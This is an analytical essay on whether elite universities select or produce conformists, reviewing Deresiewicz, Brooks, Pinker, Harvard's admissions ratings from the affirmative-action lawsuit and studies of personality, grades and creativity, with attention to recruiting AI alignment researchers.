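# Do elite universities select conformists? The argument, the evidence and what it means for recruiting AI alignment researchers

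## What is the "excellent sheep" argument?

The "excellent sheep" argument is a criticism of elite universities, such as Harvard, Yale, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge, which admit a small share of their applicants and are prestigious among employers. Critics say these universities gather students who are clever, diligent and very good at meeting other people's expectations, but that few of them think for themselves. The phrase comes from a Yale undergraduate. William Deresiewicz, who taught English there for ten years, had been telling a class that the life of the mind requires solitude, and the student asked whether he meant that they were all "just, like, really excellent sheep". He later used the phrase as the title of a book.

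The argument matters to anyone who hires researchers, including those who recruit for AI alignment. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and is the technical core of the wider field of AI safety. Alignment is a young field, and several of its student groups and training programmes recruit at elite colleges. If it is short of original thinkers, and if Deresiewicz is right about who attends these colleges, its recruiters are searching where original thinkers are scarcest. But most people who make the argument have future bankers, lawyers and politicians in mind, so applying it to researchers takes some extra steps.

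### Fear of failure and the pull of security

Deresiewicz first made his case in *The Disadvantages of an Elite Education*, a 2008 essay in The American Scholar. He argues that students at elite colleges have succeeded at everything since childhood, so their sense of who they are depends on success, and the prospect of failing terrifies them. In his view, this fear makes them avoid risks, including independent thought, which requires stepping outside the assumptions of a system that has rewarded them all their lives. He writes that most of his students were bright and creative but seemed "content to color within the lines" that their education had drawn for them.

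The security of an expensive degree adds a second pressure, because it opens the way to well-paid careers but makes modest ones feel like a waste. A Yale graduate who thinks of becoming a schoolteacher has to wonder how she will face her classmates at the twentieth reunion. Deresiewicz also says that elite graduates who do choose a risky path give it up sooner than others. For a research recruiter this may be the most interesting claim in the essay, since work without settled methods involves long stretches of failure, but it is also one of the worst supported. His evidence is the impressions of two graduate students in his department, one from Yale and one from Harvard, about friends who wanted to write poetry. They said their college friends had quit within a year or two, while people they knew from less prestigious colleges were still writing. Even if the pattern is real, the Harvard poets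 may have quit because they had better offers, not because they were afraid.

In *Excellent Sheep* (2014), Deresiewicz calls the underlying habit of mind credentialism, meaning that students come to treat life as the accumulation of gold stars and cannot imagine doing anything that would not fit on a résumé. By his count, economics was the largest major at three of the twenty top-ranked American universities and liberal-arts colleges in 1995, and at between eight and fourteen of them in 2013. In 2007, about half of the Harvard seniors who had full-time jobs waiting were going into finance or consulting. His figures for 2010 do not quite agree. The book has nearly half of Harvard's graduates still entering those two industries, while The New Republic's *Don't Send Your Kid to the Ivy League*, the magazine excerpt that made the book famous, has about a third at several top colleges, including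 Harvard. In *We Aren't Raising Adults*, a 2022 essay, he lists five fields that elite graduates herd into (law, medicine, finance, consulting and tech) and calls this "a species of conformity", by which he means copying the adults one hopes to become.

Graduates who make the same choice may be imitating one another, or they may all be responding to the same salaries. According to Harvard Gazette's *Leaders or followers?* (2014), Rakesh Khurana, then dean of Harvard College, made a similar point when Deresiewicz spoke at Harvard, arguing that students and their parents reasonably worry about careers in a time of declining prospects. Deresiewicz answered that the careerism was older than the 2008 recession, and that a Harvard graduate can count on a comfortable life anyway. His answer has some force, but it doesn't show whether students at Ohio State would behave any differently if the same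 banks recruited them.

His best first-hand reporting comes from a day he spent on Yale's admissions committee in the spring of 2008, when it was considering applicants from eastern Pennsylvania. Staff had already scored each applicant from one to four. The ones were in, the threes and fours needed some special claim, such as a very rich donor for a parent, and the committee chose among the twos. Yale was using holistic admissions, which considers grades and tests together with essays, activities, recommendations and judgements of character. Exam-based admissions, the alternative, relies on examination scores alone or nearly so. An applicant with only five or six extracurricular activities was already in trouble. Yet the committee usually turned down those who had nothing except the numbers and the résumé, with remarks like "no spark", and it found one applicant with a huge number of activities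 and nine letters of recommendation "too intense".

Deresiewicz concludes that selecting by grades and by the number of activities favours "the faithful drudge" over "the original mind". The scene supports him only in part, because the committee was looking for something special and rejecting drudges. It seems to have rewarded applicants who had done years of dutiful work and also presented a distinctive self. Nobody can tell from one day on the committee whether looking for a distinctive self picks out original people or just well-advised ones.

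### An older complaint

The New York Review of Books, in its review of *Excellent Sheep*, traced the complaint that American students are docile back to 1837, when Ralph Waldo Emerson told a Harvard audience that colleges made bookworms instead of original thinkers. The age of the complaint casts doubt on the idea that students have recently become more docile, but not on the idea that elite students differ from other students, which is the one that matters for recruiting.

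The journalist William H. Whyte made the twentieth-century version of the argument in *The Organization Man* (1956). He described middle-class Americans who had given themselves over to large organisations, including physics PhDs in government laboratories as well as corporate trainees. He thought a new "Social Ethic" was justifying their surrender. Its followers believed that the group is the source of creativity, that belonging is a person's deepest need, and that science can supply that belonging. Whyte expressly said he was not attacking conformity, though later writers often reduce his argument to that. He called nonconformity "an empty goal" and did not object to grey flannel suits.

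Whyte also argued, as Deresiewicz does not, that the outstanding scientist is nearly the opposite of the company man, because such a person is loyal to the work and uses the organisation as a means of doing it (Pearson reproduces the passage). But Whyte blamed conformity on corporate life and the vocational courses that prepared students for it (by 1954 business administration was the largest undergraduate field outside education), and these have little to do with selective admissions. If he was right about the country as a whole, elite students were conformists because nearly everyone was.

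David Brooks, a newspaper and magazine columnist, applied the complaint to elite students in *The Organization Kid*, published in The Atlantic in 2001. He visited Princeton and found students who scheduled appointments to talk to their friends and almost never contradicted a professor. The sociologist Robert Wuthnow told him that they were "eager to conform". Unlike the anxious young people in Deresiewicz's book, Brooks's students were happy with their lives. In *Generating Folly* (2001), Wes Tooke, a columnist for Princeton's alumni magazine, mocked Brooks for research that consisted of a campus visit and some talks with administrators and with students whom professors had recommended. The objection is serious because professors who are asked for names will tend to think of students who get on well with them. Brooks also cited national surveys in which teenagers of all kinds came out as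 cheerful, cooperative and respectful of authority. As he says himself, this makes elite students an extreme case of a general type, so elite colleges explain less of the students' conformity.

Brooks (2024), in *How the Ivy League Broke America*, shifted the blame from the students to the measures colleges use to choose them. Millennial's *Reimagining Our Broken Meritocracy* (2024) quotes the central passage, where he says that grades show who is persistent, self-disciplined and compliant, but not who is creative or brave. He adds that students who must get straight A's cannot concentrate on the subjects they love. Harvard Gazette's *How academia can help America heal* (2026) reports that he was still making the case at Harvard in February 2026. This version of the argument is the easiest to test, because psychologists have measured how personality relates to grades.

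### Compared with whom?

The best-known reply came from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, in *The Trouble With Harvard*, which The New Republic published in September 2014. His first objection is that Deresiewicz never compares elite students with anyone else in his article. Showing that they are unusually timid or incurious would require comparing them with students at other colleges, people their age in general, or elite students of the past. Pinker also does not recognise the description from his decades of teaching such students.

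There were data on only one point, and Pinker argues that they tend to count against Deresiewicz. Deresiewicz had cited a survey showing that students' emotional well-being was at a record low. About half of the students rated their emotional health above average, down from more than 60 percent in 1985. Pinker says that this fall might be a gain in realism, since 60 percent of people cannot all be above average. Students at private universities also rated themselves higher than students at public ones did. Deresiewicz describes students at less prestigious colleges as more interesting, more curious and more open, but Pinker says that he had no basis for this.

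Other reviewers made the same complaint about the book. Greenberg (2014), in *White People Problems*, called its claims "statistical generalizations without statistics" and pointed out that most of the informants were former students or people Deresiewicz had met on his lecture tours. Deresiewicz acknowledges in the book's introduction, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, that he drew on his teaching, on talks at campuses across the country, and on the many emails that followed the 2008 essay, most of them from current students and recent graduates. He answers "Surely not" to the question of whether all of them are sheep. Letters like these show that unhappy, directionless students exist at elite colleges, but not how common they are, because readers who disagreed had less reason to write.

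The objection about comparison is valid, but a lack of evidence for a difference doesn't show that there is none. Pinker's report that he doesn't recognise the sheep doesn't settle the question either, because it is one teacher's impression against another's.

His second objection is that the problem arises because Harvard gives academic merit too little weight. He says it is common knowledge that Harvard picks at most 10 percent of its students on academic merit and the rest holistically, giving weight to athletics, the arts, charity and travel. He infers that race, donations and family ties to the college count too. Admissions officers defend this practice as a way to avoid a class full of grinds, so in Pinker's telling they share Deresiewicz's fear of sheep and have built the system around it. Students then keep doing what got them in. He says that a few weeks into each term his lecture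 hall is half empty because students are rowing, rehearsing or dancing.

Pinker would have colleges rely on standardised tests, or take a share of the class from the top scorers and draw the rest by lottery from qualified applicants. In defence of testing, he puts the correlation between family social and economic status and scores on the SAT, the main American admissions test, at about 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Status therefore accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in scores. He says that test-preparation courses raise scores by a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. To counter the stereotype that high scorers are dull, he cites a long-term study of precocious teenagers, many of whom later did well in the arts as well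 as the sciences.

Brooks and Deresiewicz think that elite colleges overrate academic credentials, while Pinker thinks they underrate academic merit. These views conflict much less when grades and test scores are considered separately. A perfect transcript takes years of doing what teachers ask, including in classes that bore the student, while a high test score takes ability and only a morning of work. A college could easily put too much weight on grades and too little on test scores. The critics still disagree about intelligence, which Brooks says the system overrates and Pinker wants colleges to select for far more strictly.

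Neither side denies that elite students are able and disciplined. Pinker reports that employers treat an Ivy League degree as a certificate of those two qualities. Recruiters might also note his concession that the honours programme of a 50,000-student public university can attract students who rival those at an Ivy, and that in many fields the best departments are at lesser-known universities that move faster into new areas.

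### Selection, treatment and sorting

"Elite colleges produce conformists" can mean several things, and Deresiewicz has said most of them. In the 2008 essay, he writes that the students who get in are the ones who have best learned to work within the system. That is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who was admitted. In the book, he writes that students do not arrive "as a herd of sheep" and that most are idealistic and curious. If they leave as sheep, something changed them in between. A change caused by the college is a treatment effect. The crowding of graduates into banks and consultancies might instead be a sorting effect, a difference that comes from which graduates a career attracts.

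The first two are harder to separate than they look, because Deresiewicz's "system" starts long before college and includes ambitious parents, private schools, tutors and the contest for admission. Ahamed (2014) reports in *Revisiting Deresiewicz, Part I* that he spreads the responsibility across all of them. If that childhood makes people timid, that is a treatment effect, but it looks like selection to a college, or to someone recruiting there, because the students were already timid when they arrived.

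To find a selection effect, researchers would have to measure students on arrival and compare them with equally able people who went elsewhere. They would also have to specify what they were measuring. Originality, the capacity to produce new and useful ideas, might show up in a laboratory test of creativity, a prize or a patent, and these measures may disagree. For personality, most psychologists use the Big Five, which are traits measured by questionnaire: openness (curiosity, imagination and a liking for new ideas), conscientiousness (being organised, persistent and dutiful), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness and conscientiousness are separate traits, and many people are high in both. Critics would therefore need to show that elite students are less open or less original than others of the same ability, not just that they are unusually conscientious. A finding that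 they are equally or more open or original would count against a selection effect.

Testing for a treatment effect requires following students over time. If students grow more cautious between their first year and their last, and similar students at other colleges do not, the college is the likely cause. The best comparison group would be applicants whom the elite college accepted but who enrolled elsewhere, because the same committee admitted both groups. If the gap in caution between the groups is as wide on the first day as on the last, the college did not cause it.

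Sorting, the effect that people who use this argument most often forget, can help recruiters. If most of a Harvard class wants safety and prestige, a field that is obscure, poorly paid and slightly embarrassing to explain to family will get few applications from that majority, and the people who do apply will be unusual for Harvard. If the field then becomes rich and fashionable, it will start to attract the majority, and the average recruit will become more conventional even though the college has not changed. Researchers could test for sorting by comparing graduates who enter a field with classmates who don't, and early recruits with later ones.

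Each effect would call for a different remedy. If admissions committees screen out original people, recruiters should go to other colleges. If four years on campus make students less original, recruiters could stay at elite universities and approach students in their first year. If sorting is the problem, the field should change how it presents its jobs.

### From complaint to hiring advice

Suppose the critics are right that elite students are, on average, more able and more diligent than others but less original. A research field should then avoid them only if it needs originality more than it needs the ability and diligence that elite colleges select for.

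That depends on the state of the field. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished mature sciences, whose members share methods and model solutions and work on puzzles that everyone recognises, from less developed fields. Researchers in these fields, usually called preparadigmatic, do not yet agree on basic concepts, on which problems matter or on what would count as solving one. A gifted student who does every assignment well can go far in a mature science, where some conformity about methods even helps because it makes results easier to compare, but a preparadigmatic field has no agreed assignments. People in AI alignment disagree about how far this describes their own work, much of which now consists of experiments on existing models and resembles ordinary engineering.

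Even a preparadigmatic field needs people who can do the mathematics and finish what they start, so a recruiter has to decide how much ability and persistence to give up for originality, and where to find original people without giving up as much. Deresiewicz suggests one place to look. He writes in The American Scholar that some students are at second-tier colleges because they have a more independent spirit. They ignored the classes that bored them and put their effort into the few things they cared about. He doesn't estimate how many such students there are, and the ones he describes sat in their rooms reading and writing in their journals, which is weaker evidence of promise in mathematics than in fiction.

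## Do selective admissions reward conformity?

The independent students Deresiewicz admires would have had uneven transcripts, and a college that chose by grades alone would have turned most of them away. Under holistic admissions, an applicant can make up for a weak transcript with something else. Kim and Bastedo (2025) note that selective institutions also consider demographic characteristics, and that the criteria keep changing.

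Selective colleges could reward conformity by favouring people who reliably do what teachers ask, or by turning away people who disagree, give offence or don't fit in. Large studies of personality and grades show fairly clearly how much diligence helps. The evidence for the second possibility is much thinner and comes mostly from Harvard, but recruiters looking for original researchers should probably worry more about that possibility.

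### Where "character" came from

Harvard, Yale and Princeton began to judge applicants' character in the 1920s because they wanted fewer Jewish students, as the sociologist Jerome Karabel recounts in *The Chosen* (2005). Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, first proposed capping Jewish students at 15 percent. After critics attacked the cap, he had admissions officers ask people who knew the applicants about their character. Princeton's president had already limited enrolment in 1921, and the university began to admit on "scholarship and character", according to its alumni magazine (Princeton University, 2006). Karabel writes that judging character made "enormous discretion" central to admissions.

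According to *Assessing Admissions* (2006), Harvard Magazine's review of the book, the three colleges wanted discretion so that they could reject applicants with impeccable academic records. They feared that wealthy Protestant families would desert them, as they had deserted Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania. *The legacy of exclusion*, in the Los Angeles Times, traces the elaborate modern application to the same effort.

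"Character" therefore began as a test of whether a young man would fit in with the students already there, which is close to what the critics mean by conformity. But the criterion may now serve a different purpose. The discretion that let Harvard reject a brilliant student from the wrong family also lets it admit an odd one with a C in French. The best source on how admissions officers use that discretion now is a lawsuit.

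### What Harvard's readers score

In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to affirmative action, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard won in the district court in 2019, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against it and largely ended the use of race in admissions. The trial made public many documents that Harvard had kept confidential, including *Reading Procedures* (2018), the instructions for staff who read applications to the class of 2023.

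A reader gives each applicant an academic, an extracurricular, an athletic and a personal rating, rates the recommendation letters under the heading "school support", and adds an overall rating. The main scale runs from 1, the best, to 4. Leaving out athletics, these are the usual requirements:

| Rating | Academic | Extracurricular | Personal | School support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near-perfect grades and scores, usually with unusual creativity and perhaps original scholarship | National-level or professional achievement | Outstanding character, with unwavering support from recommenders | "The best of a career" |
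| 2 | Top grades, with SAT scores from the mid-700s or an ACT score of 33 or more | A post such as class president, newspaper editor or concertmaster | Very strong character, perhaps with leadership or unusual maturity | "One of the best" |
| 3 | Excellent grades, with somewhat lower scores | Solid participation without distinction | Generally positive, perhaps neutral | Generally positive, perhaps generic |
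| 4 | Respectable grades and scores | Little or no participation | Questionable or worrying character | Negative or worrying |

The U.S. District Court (2019) found that Harvard uses these numbers as a starting point for discussion, not in a formula. A committee of forty admissions officers fills about 1,600 places by majority vote.

For most applicants, Harvard's academic rating mainly measures grades and test scores. The scale mentions creativity only in its description of a 1, the top rating, which few applicants get. Harvard professors often vouch for the creative work behind that rating. To get a 2, an applicant needs high grades and scores, and perhaps a prize in a competition, but no original ideas. Harvard does say it wants originality. Its handbook for alumni interviewers lists "intellectual imagination" as a critical factor, and creative ability can earn an applicant a "tip", Harvard's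 word for extra weight.

Some of the largest admissions advantages go to recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of faculty and staff, and applicants on a special interest list kept by the dean or director. A student who gets in because her mother went to Harvard wasn't selected for conformity or originality, so admissions like hers weaken any filter that the rest of the process applies.

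### Grades, tests and diligence

Studies that compare personality questionnaires with academic results offer a check on Brooks's claim about grades. Mammadov (2022) pooled the results of such studies in a meta-analysis. *Beyond Competencies* (Roemer, Lechner and Rammstedt, 2022) reports that the meta-analysis found correlations with academic achievement of .27 for conscientiousness and .16 for openness. Squaring these correlations shows that conscientiousness is associated with about 7 percent of the variation in achievement, and openness with under 3 percent. Cognitive ability matters more than either trait.

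Openness and conscientiousness are correlated, so part of the figure for openness might be due to conscientiousness. *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association* (Dang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separated them by putting all five traits into one model, using 84 studies with a total of 45,477 university students. The model estimates each trait's unique effect, meaning how many standard deviations higher a student's grades tend to be if she is one standard deviation higher on that trait and the same on the other four. The effect was .199 for conscientiousness, .060 for openness, .034 for agreeableness and −.062 for extraversion. The effect for neuroticism was too small to distinguish from zero.

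These effects are modest. Suppose that grade averages at a college have a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a four-point scale. A student who is one standard deviation more conscientious than a classmate, and otherwise has the same personality, would average about 0.08 points higher. The same difference in openness would correspond to about 0.02 points.

In both analyses, openness goes with slightly higher grades, so a college that raises its grade requirement should expect a class that is a little more open as well as more conscientious. Students gain little from curiosity, though, and between two equally able applicants the more diligent one will usually have the better transcript. The effect on the most original people, at the far end of the range, is a separate question.

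The result for agreeableness counts against part of the sheep argument. Agreeable people are cooperative and try to keep the peace, so if professors rewarded pleasing behaviour, agreeable students should have clearly better grades. Their grades are almost no better, and Dang and colleagues found that the link was even weaker in more individualistic countries. Conscientiousness is harder to interpret, because Roemer and colleagues describe it as including rule-following. A student who works late because she loves number theory may give the same answers on a questionnaire as one who works late because the assignment is due tomorrow.

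Admissions officers look at school grades, which contrast more sharply with tests. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Teacher-Assigned Grades, Student Personality, and Standardized Test Scores* (Westphal, Vock and Kretschmann, 2021) studied 14,710 German ninth-graders. More conscientious pupils had better grades, with correlations of .19 in mathematics and .21 in German, but slightly worse scores on standardised tests (−.13 in mathematics and −.10 in reading). More open pupils had better grades in German (.18) and better reading scores (.19), but openness had little to do with mathematics. Test scores explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in grades, and personality explained another 8 to 10 percent.

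This finding probably overstates how much a pupil's temperament matters to her grades. Taken at face value, it makes temperament about as important as what she knows. Earlier research that Westphal and colleagues cite found that test scores explain 25 to 35 percent of the variation in grades. German pupils also attend different types of school depending on their attainment, and if teachers mark them against their classmates, the same grade reflects different amounts of knowledge at different schools. The personality measure was also crude, with two questions per trait. For conscientiousness, pupils were asked whether they did a thorough job and whether they tended to be lazy. Pupils at demanding schools may call themselves lazy because everyone around them works so hard, and that alone could make the correlation between conscientiousness and test scores negative.

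Roemer and colleagues ran a stricter analysis on 7,861 pupils from another cohort of the same national survey. Personality still predicted grades almost as well after they accounted for pupils' knowledge of the subject, reasoning ability and family background. Open pupils got better grades partly because they knew more, but knowledge explained very little of conscientious pupils' advantage. Teachers may give conscientious pupils better grades simply because they like them, or grades may reflect real work, such as homework and revision for a particular exam, that a general test of competence misses.

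Test scores select for ability without much regard to diligence, which is part of their appeal to Pinker, while grades select for both. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* reviews studies in which ability and conscientiousness predict grades independently. A clever student can therefore reach a B+ average with less effort than her classmates, but probably not a perfect average, because even brilliant work in physics earns no more than an A, which can't make up for a C in history. A college whose applicants nearly all have top grades is therefore selecting for consistent effort more strongly than the average correlations between conscientiousness and grades suggest.

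Even so, elite students are not uniformly diligent. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, says college admissions generally doesn't select "directly or heavily" on personality traits (quoted in Ruth, 2013). He and a colleague found that conscientious students do better at college than their school grades and test scores would predict. If admissions had screened out everyone who wasn't conscientious, there would be no differences in conscientiousness left to predict performance.

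### Do good students have original ideas?

*Creativity and Academic Achievement* (Gajda, Karwowski and Beghetto, 2017) combined 120 studies with 52,578 participants and found an average correlation of .22 between creativity and academic achievement. The link was stronger when researchers tested creativity than when they asked people how creative they were, and stronger with standardised tests of achievement than with grades. Selecting students by achievement should therefore raise the average creativity of a class somewhat, and standardised tests should do this better than grades. The evidence is weakened by its reliance on creativity tests, which typically give people a few minutes to list unusual uses for an object such as a brick, a different skill from finding a new approach to a research problem.

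In *Do Traditional Admissions Criteria Reflect Applicant Creativity?*, Pretz and Kaufman (2017) gave about 600 college applicants several measures of creativity, including self-ratings, and compared the results with conventional credentials such as test scores and class rank. The credentials were only weakly related to creativity. However, people overrate themselves, and applicants to the same kind of college tend to resemble one another, which makes any correlation among them look weaker. Still, the finding fits the meta-analysis. Selecting on ordinary credentials doesn't screen out creative applicants, but credentials are a poor guide to which applicants are more creative.

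The psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues tried to measure abilities that the SAT does not. In their Rainbow Project, reported in 2006, students at several American colleges captioned cartoons, made up stories and took tests of practical judgement. Adding these measures to the SAT roughly doubled the share of the variation in first-year grades that the researchers could predict. Sternberg later became a dean at Tufts University, which let applicants write optional essays on unusual topics and scored the essays partly for creativity. The students it admitted with the help of these scores did about as well academically as their classmates.

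His trials show that a college can look for creativity without lowering its academic standards, but not that it would find original people, because his main measure of success was college grades. Grades are an odd way to test a measure of creativity, since the complaint is that grades don't measure creativity. The Rainbow students were not a random sample, and Tufts didn't assign applicants at random to the old and new procedures, so the students it chose may have differed in other ways.

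### Activities and letters

Harvard's examples for an extracurricular rating of 2 are class president, newspaper editor and concertmaster. All three are posts in existing institutions, and teachers or fellow students decide who gets them. A teenager who spends her evenings working through a topology textbook holds no such post. She can still earn a 1 if her work brings national recognition, and the scale makes allowances for a job or family duties, but it has no place for serious private work that nobody has recognised yet. Harvard's reviewers complained that several applicants in one set of training cases had no extracurricular "niche", and asked of one, "What, exactly, will she do at Harvard?"

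Recommendation letters make an applicant dependent on the goodwill of particular adults. Harvard's readers must rate letters from two teachers and a counsellor for each competitive candidate. Recommenders' support also counts towards the personal rating, where a 1 goes with "unqualified and unwavering support". This favours students whom everybody likes. A student who impresses her mathematics teacher more than anyone else has in twenty years, but has spent the year arguing with her English teacher, is worse off than her talent would suggest.

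How much recommendation letters hurt creative pupils depends on what teachers think of them. The evidence usually cited is a small study, *Creativity: Asset or Burden in the Classroom?* (1995), in which Westby and Dawson asked 16 primary-school teachers to rate their favourite and least favourite pupils on a list of traits, then compared the ratings with a profile of a typical creative child. The least favourite pupils tended to fit the profile, which included being impulsive, being a nonconformist and making up rules as one goes along, while the favourites tended not to. Nobody had tested whether the children were creative, so the study may show only that teachers prefer pupils who are easy to manage. That preference would still hurt a nonconformist who needs a letter, but 16 teachers of young children are a poor guide to what a high-school teacher will write about a gifted and difficult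 student.

### The personal rating

A preference for people who fit in would do the most harm in the personal rating, where readers have the fewest facts to go on. The District Court's list of relevant qualities includes integrity, helpfulness, courage, kindness, empathy, leadership, maturity and grit. Harvard also listed humour and sensitivity in a court filing, according to The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper. In a newsletter for school counsellors, Harvard College (2024) names integrity, maturity, strength of character and concern for others. Of all these qualities, only courage comes close to independence of mind.

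The older version of the scale did penalise dullness. For the classes whose data the court examined, a personal 4 meant "bland or somewhat negative or immature", so an obedient but dull applicant could have scored badly. Harvard rewrote the scale in 2018, perhaps in response to the lawsuit, and dropped the word "bland". Applicants now get credit for "positive citizenship" and "camaraderie with peers", and readers consider what they would add to conversation in the dining hall. Quiet applicants have some protection, because readers are also told to give higher ratings to those who seem reflective or insightful. On balance, though, the rewrite gives more credit for being good company.

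A 2012 Harvard training casebook gives some idea of how readers apply such standards. Avi-Yonah and McCafferty (2018) reported on it in the Crimson article *‘Arrogance.’ ‘Small-Town Insecurity.’ Here's Why Harvard Hesitates to Accept Some Applicants*. The casebook describes eleven past applicants under false names. Harvard listed "arrogance" as a concern about two of them. It put one on the waiting list and never admitted that applicant. The other, "Megan", had written essays that reviewers thought very good but "very negative and dismissive of her high school context". They called her school and admitted her "after many hours of debate".

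"Tracey" had good scores, a demanding curriculum and many interests, but her letters described her as driven and a bit of a "lone wolf", and her crew coach suggested that she might be depressed. Harvard put her on the waiting list and then rejected her. "Grace" had test scores suggesting that she would not be a top engineering student there, but her teachers, counsellor and interviewer all adored her, and Harvard called her a "clear admit".

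Eleven cases that Harvard picked for teaching can't show how often such things happen. Nearly all of them were borderline, so almost any flaw could have decided the outcome, and in nine of the eleven the reviewers gave strong academic work as a reason to admit. But the cases taught new staff that arrogance and solitude are grounds for hesitation and that great charm can make up for a weaker academic record. A research group would sometimes want the opposite, since someone who prefers to spend months alone with a problem may be an excellent mathematician despite being unsociable.

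The lawsuit gives another reason to distrust the personal rating. Kim and Bastedo note that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than white applicants, despite top academic performance and strong extracurricular records. The District Court found no persuasive documentary evidence of conscious prejudice, but such a gap can appear without intent when readers judge warmth and leadership from a file. The same could happen to applicants who are unusual in other ways.

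### Do personalities differ between campuses?

If these preferences strongly shaped who gets in, students at selective colleges should have noticeably different personalities from students elsewhere. For *College Student Samples Are Not Always Equivalent*, the psychologist Katherine Corker and her colleagues gave a Big Five personality questionnaire to nearly 8,600 students at 30 American colleges and universities. Average scores on all five traits differed between campuses, even after the researchers adjusted for students' demographic backgrounds.

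Personality differences between campuses were small. Campus explained only about 1 to 3 percent of the variation in students' personalities, according to *Personality differences uncovered between students at different US universities* (Jarrett, 2017). Even at 3 percent, students at a campus one standard deviation above the average campus on some trait would score, on average, only about 0.17 standard deviations above the average student. A random student from that campus would score higher than a random student from an average campus about 55 times in 100.

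Jarrett lists the campus characteristics that were linked to students' personalities, and selectivity is not among them. Larger universities had more extraverted students, and urban and diverse ones had more open students. Private colleges had more agreeable students than public ones, and expensive colleges had more neurotic ones. Colleges requiring letters of recommendation also had more agreeable students, as one would expect if teachers write warmer letters for pleasant people. This is the most suggestive result, but many of the tests found no link, and with only 30 campuses a few links will turn up by chance. The sample was also not designed to compare elite colleges with the rest, and it drew on majors such as psychology, business and nutrition, which produce few alignment researchers.

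Another study, *Who feels like they belong?*, compared students at large research universities with students at smaller liberal-arts colleges. At the start of their first year, those at the large universities were less open and more extraverted. These differences had disappeared in a second survey at the end of the year. That survey had about twice as many responses as the first, so different people may have answered, and the change may not be an effect of college. The study also didn't compare more selective colleges with less selective ones.

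Together these results make it unlikely that elite colleges are full of one personality type, but they can't rule out a penalty for a few very unusual applicants. Harvard could reject every "lone wolf" who applied without much changing its students' average personality.

### The essay

Admissions readers are most likely to penalize dissent in the essay, because applicants have to show a stranger how they think and what they care about. Harvard College suggests writing about family experiences that show an applicant's "character and personal qualities". Readers therefore judge the applicant as well as the prose, and they have no set of correct answers to grade against.

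In 2025 an 18-year-old programmer named Zach Yadegari started a public argument about these essays. He had a 4.0 grade average, scored 34 out of 36 on the ACT, and had built a calorie-counting app that he said was bringing in $30 million a year. He applied to 18 colleges and 15 rejected him, including Harvard, Yale, Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Under Harvard's 2018 instructions, his test score fit an academic rating of 2, and his business could have earned an extracurricular rating of 1. When he published his essay, hundreds of people told him it was why he had been rejected.

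Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, argues against the college essay in Persuasion's *The College Essay Is Everything That’s Wrong With America*. Rich parents can't sit the SAT for their children, he says, but they can easily write the essay or hire someone to improve it. Even without such help, a good essay requires a sense of how an educated elite likes people to talk about themselves, which includes mentioning one's achievements indirectly. Alvero and colleagues (2021) found some support for his argument in about 60,000 applications to the University of California, where essay content tracked household income more closely than SAT scores did.

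Mounk cares more about what the essay does to teenagers. He says ambitious ones begin arranging their lives around it at 14 or even 12, founding charities and collecting hardships to write about, until they can't enjoy the violin without thinking about how it will look. If he is right, admissions create some of the conformity they seem to select for, years before anyone applies.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, goes further in *Childhood and Education #12*. He collected posts from both sides and concluded that colleges check an applicant's qualifications and then mostly select for strategic dishonesty. One post is from a man who says Harvard rejected him although he had won the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which about twelve students a year win. Recruiters for a mathematical field would notice a candidate like that, but his story, like Yadegari's, is one person's account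 of a decision whose reasons he never learned.

The defenders were mostly individuals, since colleges rarely explain particular decisions. A former admissions director said that when people complain of rejection despite good grades and scores, the essay is "almost always garbage". A professor wrote that for every applicant with perfect scores there is a humbler one with nearly perfect scores who has overcome terrible circumstances and "does not seem entitled". Another application reader said that very bright students wrongly think they can hide their arrogance. This is a reasonable position for a college to take, because it has far more qualified applicants than places, its students have to live together, and a person who treats others with contempt can make a seminar worse for everyone.

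Yadegari's rejections are weak evidence for either side. Most of these colleges reject more than nine applicants in ten, so a long run of rejections is common even for very strong candidates. The fifteen decisions were also related, because American applicants usually send the same personal statement to many colleges, and a misjudged one hurts them at each. The response of Yadegari's critics is more informative than the case itself. They assumed that a reader should mark an applicant down for seeming entitled, and Harvard's casebook had also treated "arrogance" as a reason to mark an applicant down.

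Penalizing applicants for arrogance will also penalize some independent thinkers, although many arrogant people are not original. A seventeen-year-old who believes that the experts in some field are mistaken will often sound arrogant, particularly if she hasn't learned to be tactful, and an admissions officer who doesn't know the field can't tell whether she has a point.

Since the campus protests of spring 2024, more elite colleges have asked applicants to describe a disagreement and explain how they found common ground. Alex Bronzini-Vender, a Harvard student whose article Mowshowitz quotes, says applicants now try to script a disagreement that is "intriguing without being dangerous". Admissions consultants advise them to avoid politics, and one suggests writing about a time when somebody called the applicant's favourite activity a waste of time.

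Columbia, MIT, the University of Chicago and several other universities also agreed to accept records from an online platform where high-school students discuss contentious topics and rate one another on traits such as empathy, curiosity and kindness. Sal Khan, the platform's co-founder, doubts that anyone can "truly fake respect". The statistician Nate Silver called the scheme "affirmative action for boring people". This comes closer than any other part of the modern application to directly rewarding students for agreeing with their peers. A student could earn high ratings by defending an unpopular view graciously, but teenagers may find it hard to rate someone as kind when she disagrees with them about a topic such as immigration.

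None of this shows how admissions officers mark a dissenting essay. The consultants' advice reflects what they believe officers want, and they have good reason to be cautious with a client's only chance. A proper test would give officers matched essays that differ only in how unpopular the writer's opinion is. Even if the more unpopular versions did worse, colleges might be selecting people who can hide their disagreements rather than people who have none. That would be better for recruiters, because a student who wrote a cautious essay at seventeen may be quite willing to voice unpopular opinions by twenty-two.

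The University of Austin, a new private university, no longer requires an essay from strong test-takers. In 2025 it promised admission to anyone who scored at least 1460 on the SAT or the equivalent on another test, subject to basic eligibility and an integrity check. In its announcement, the university said that the usual system "selects for conformity, not character". Its graduates may eventually offer a useful comparison, but students who choose a small, new and outspokenly contrarian university are already unusual, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of who chooses to attend.

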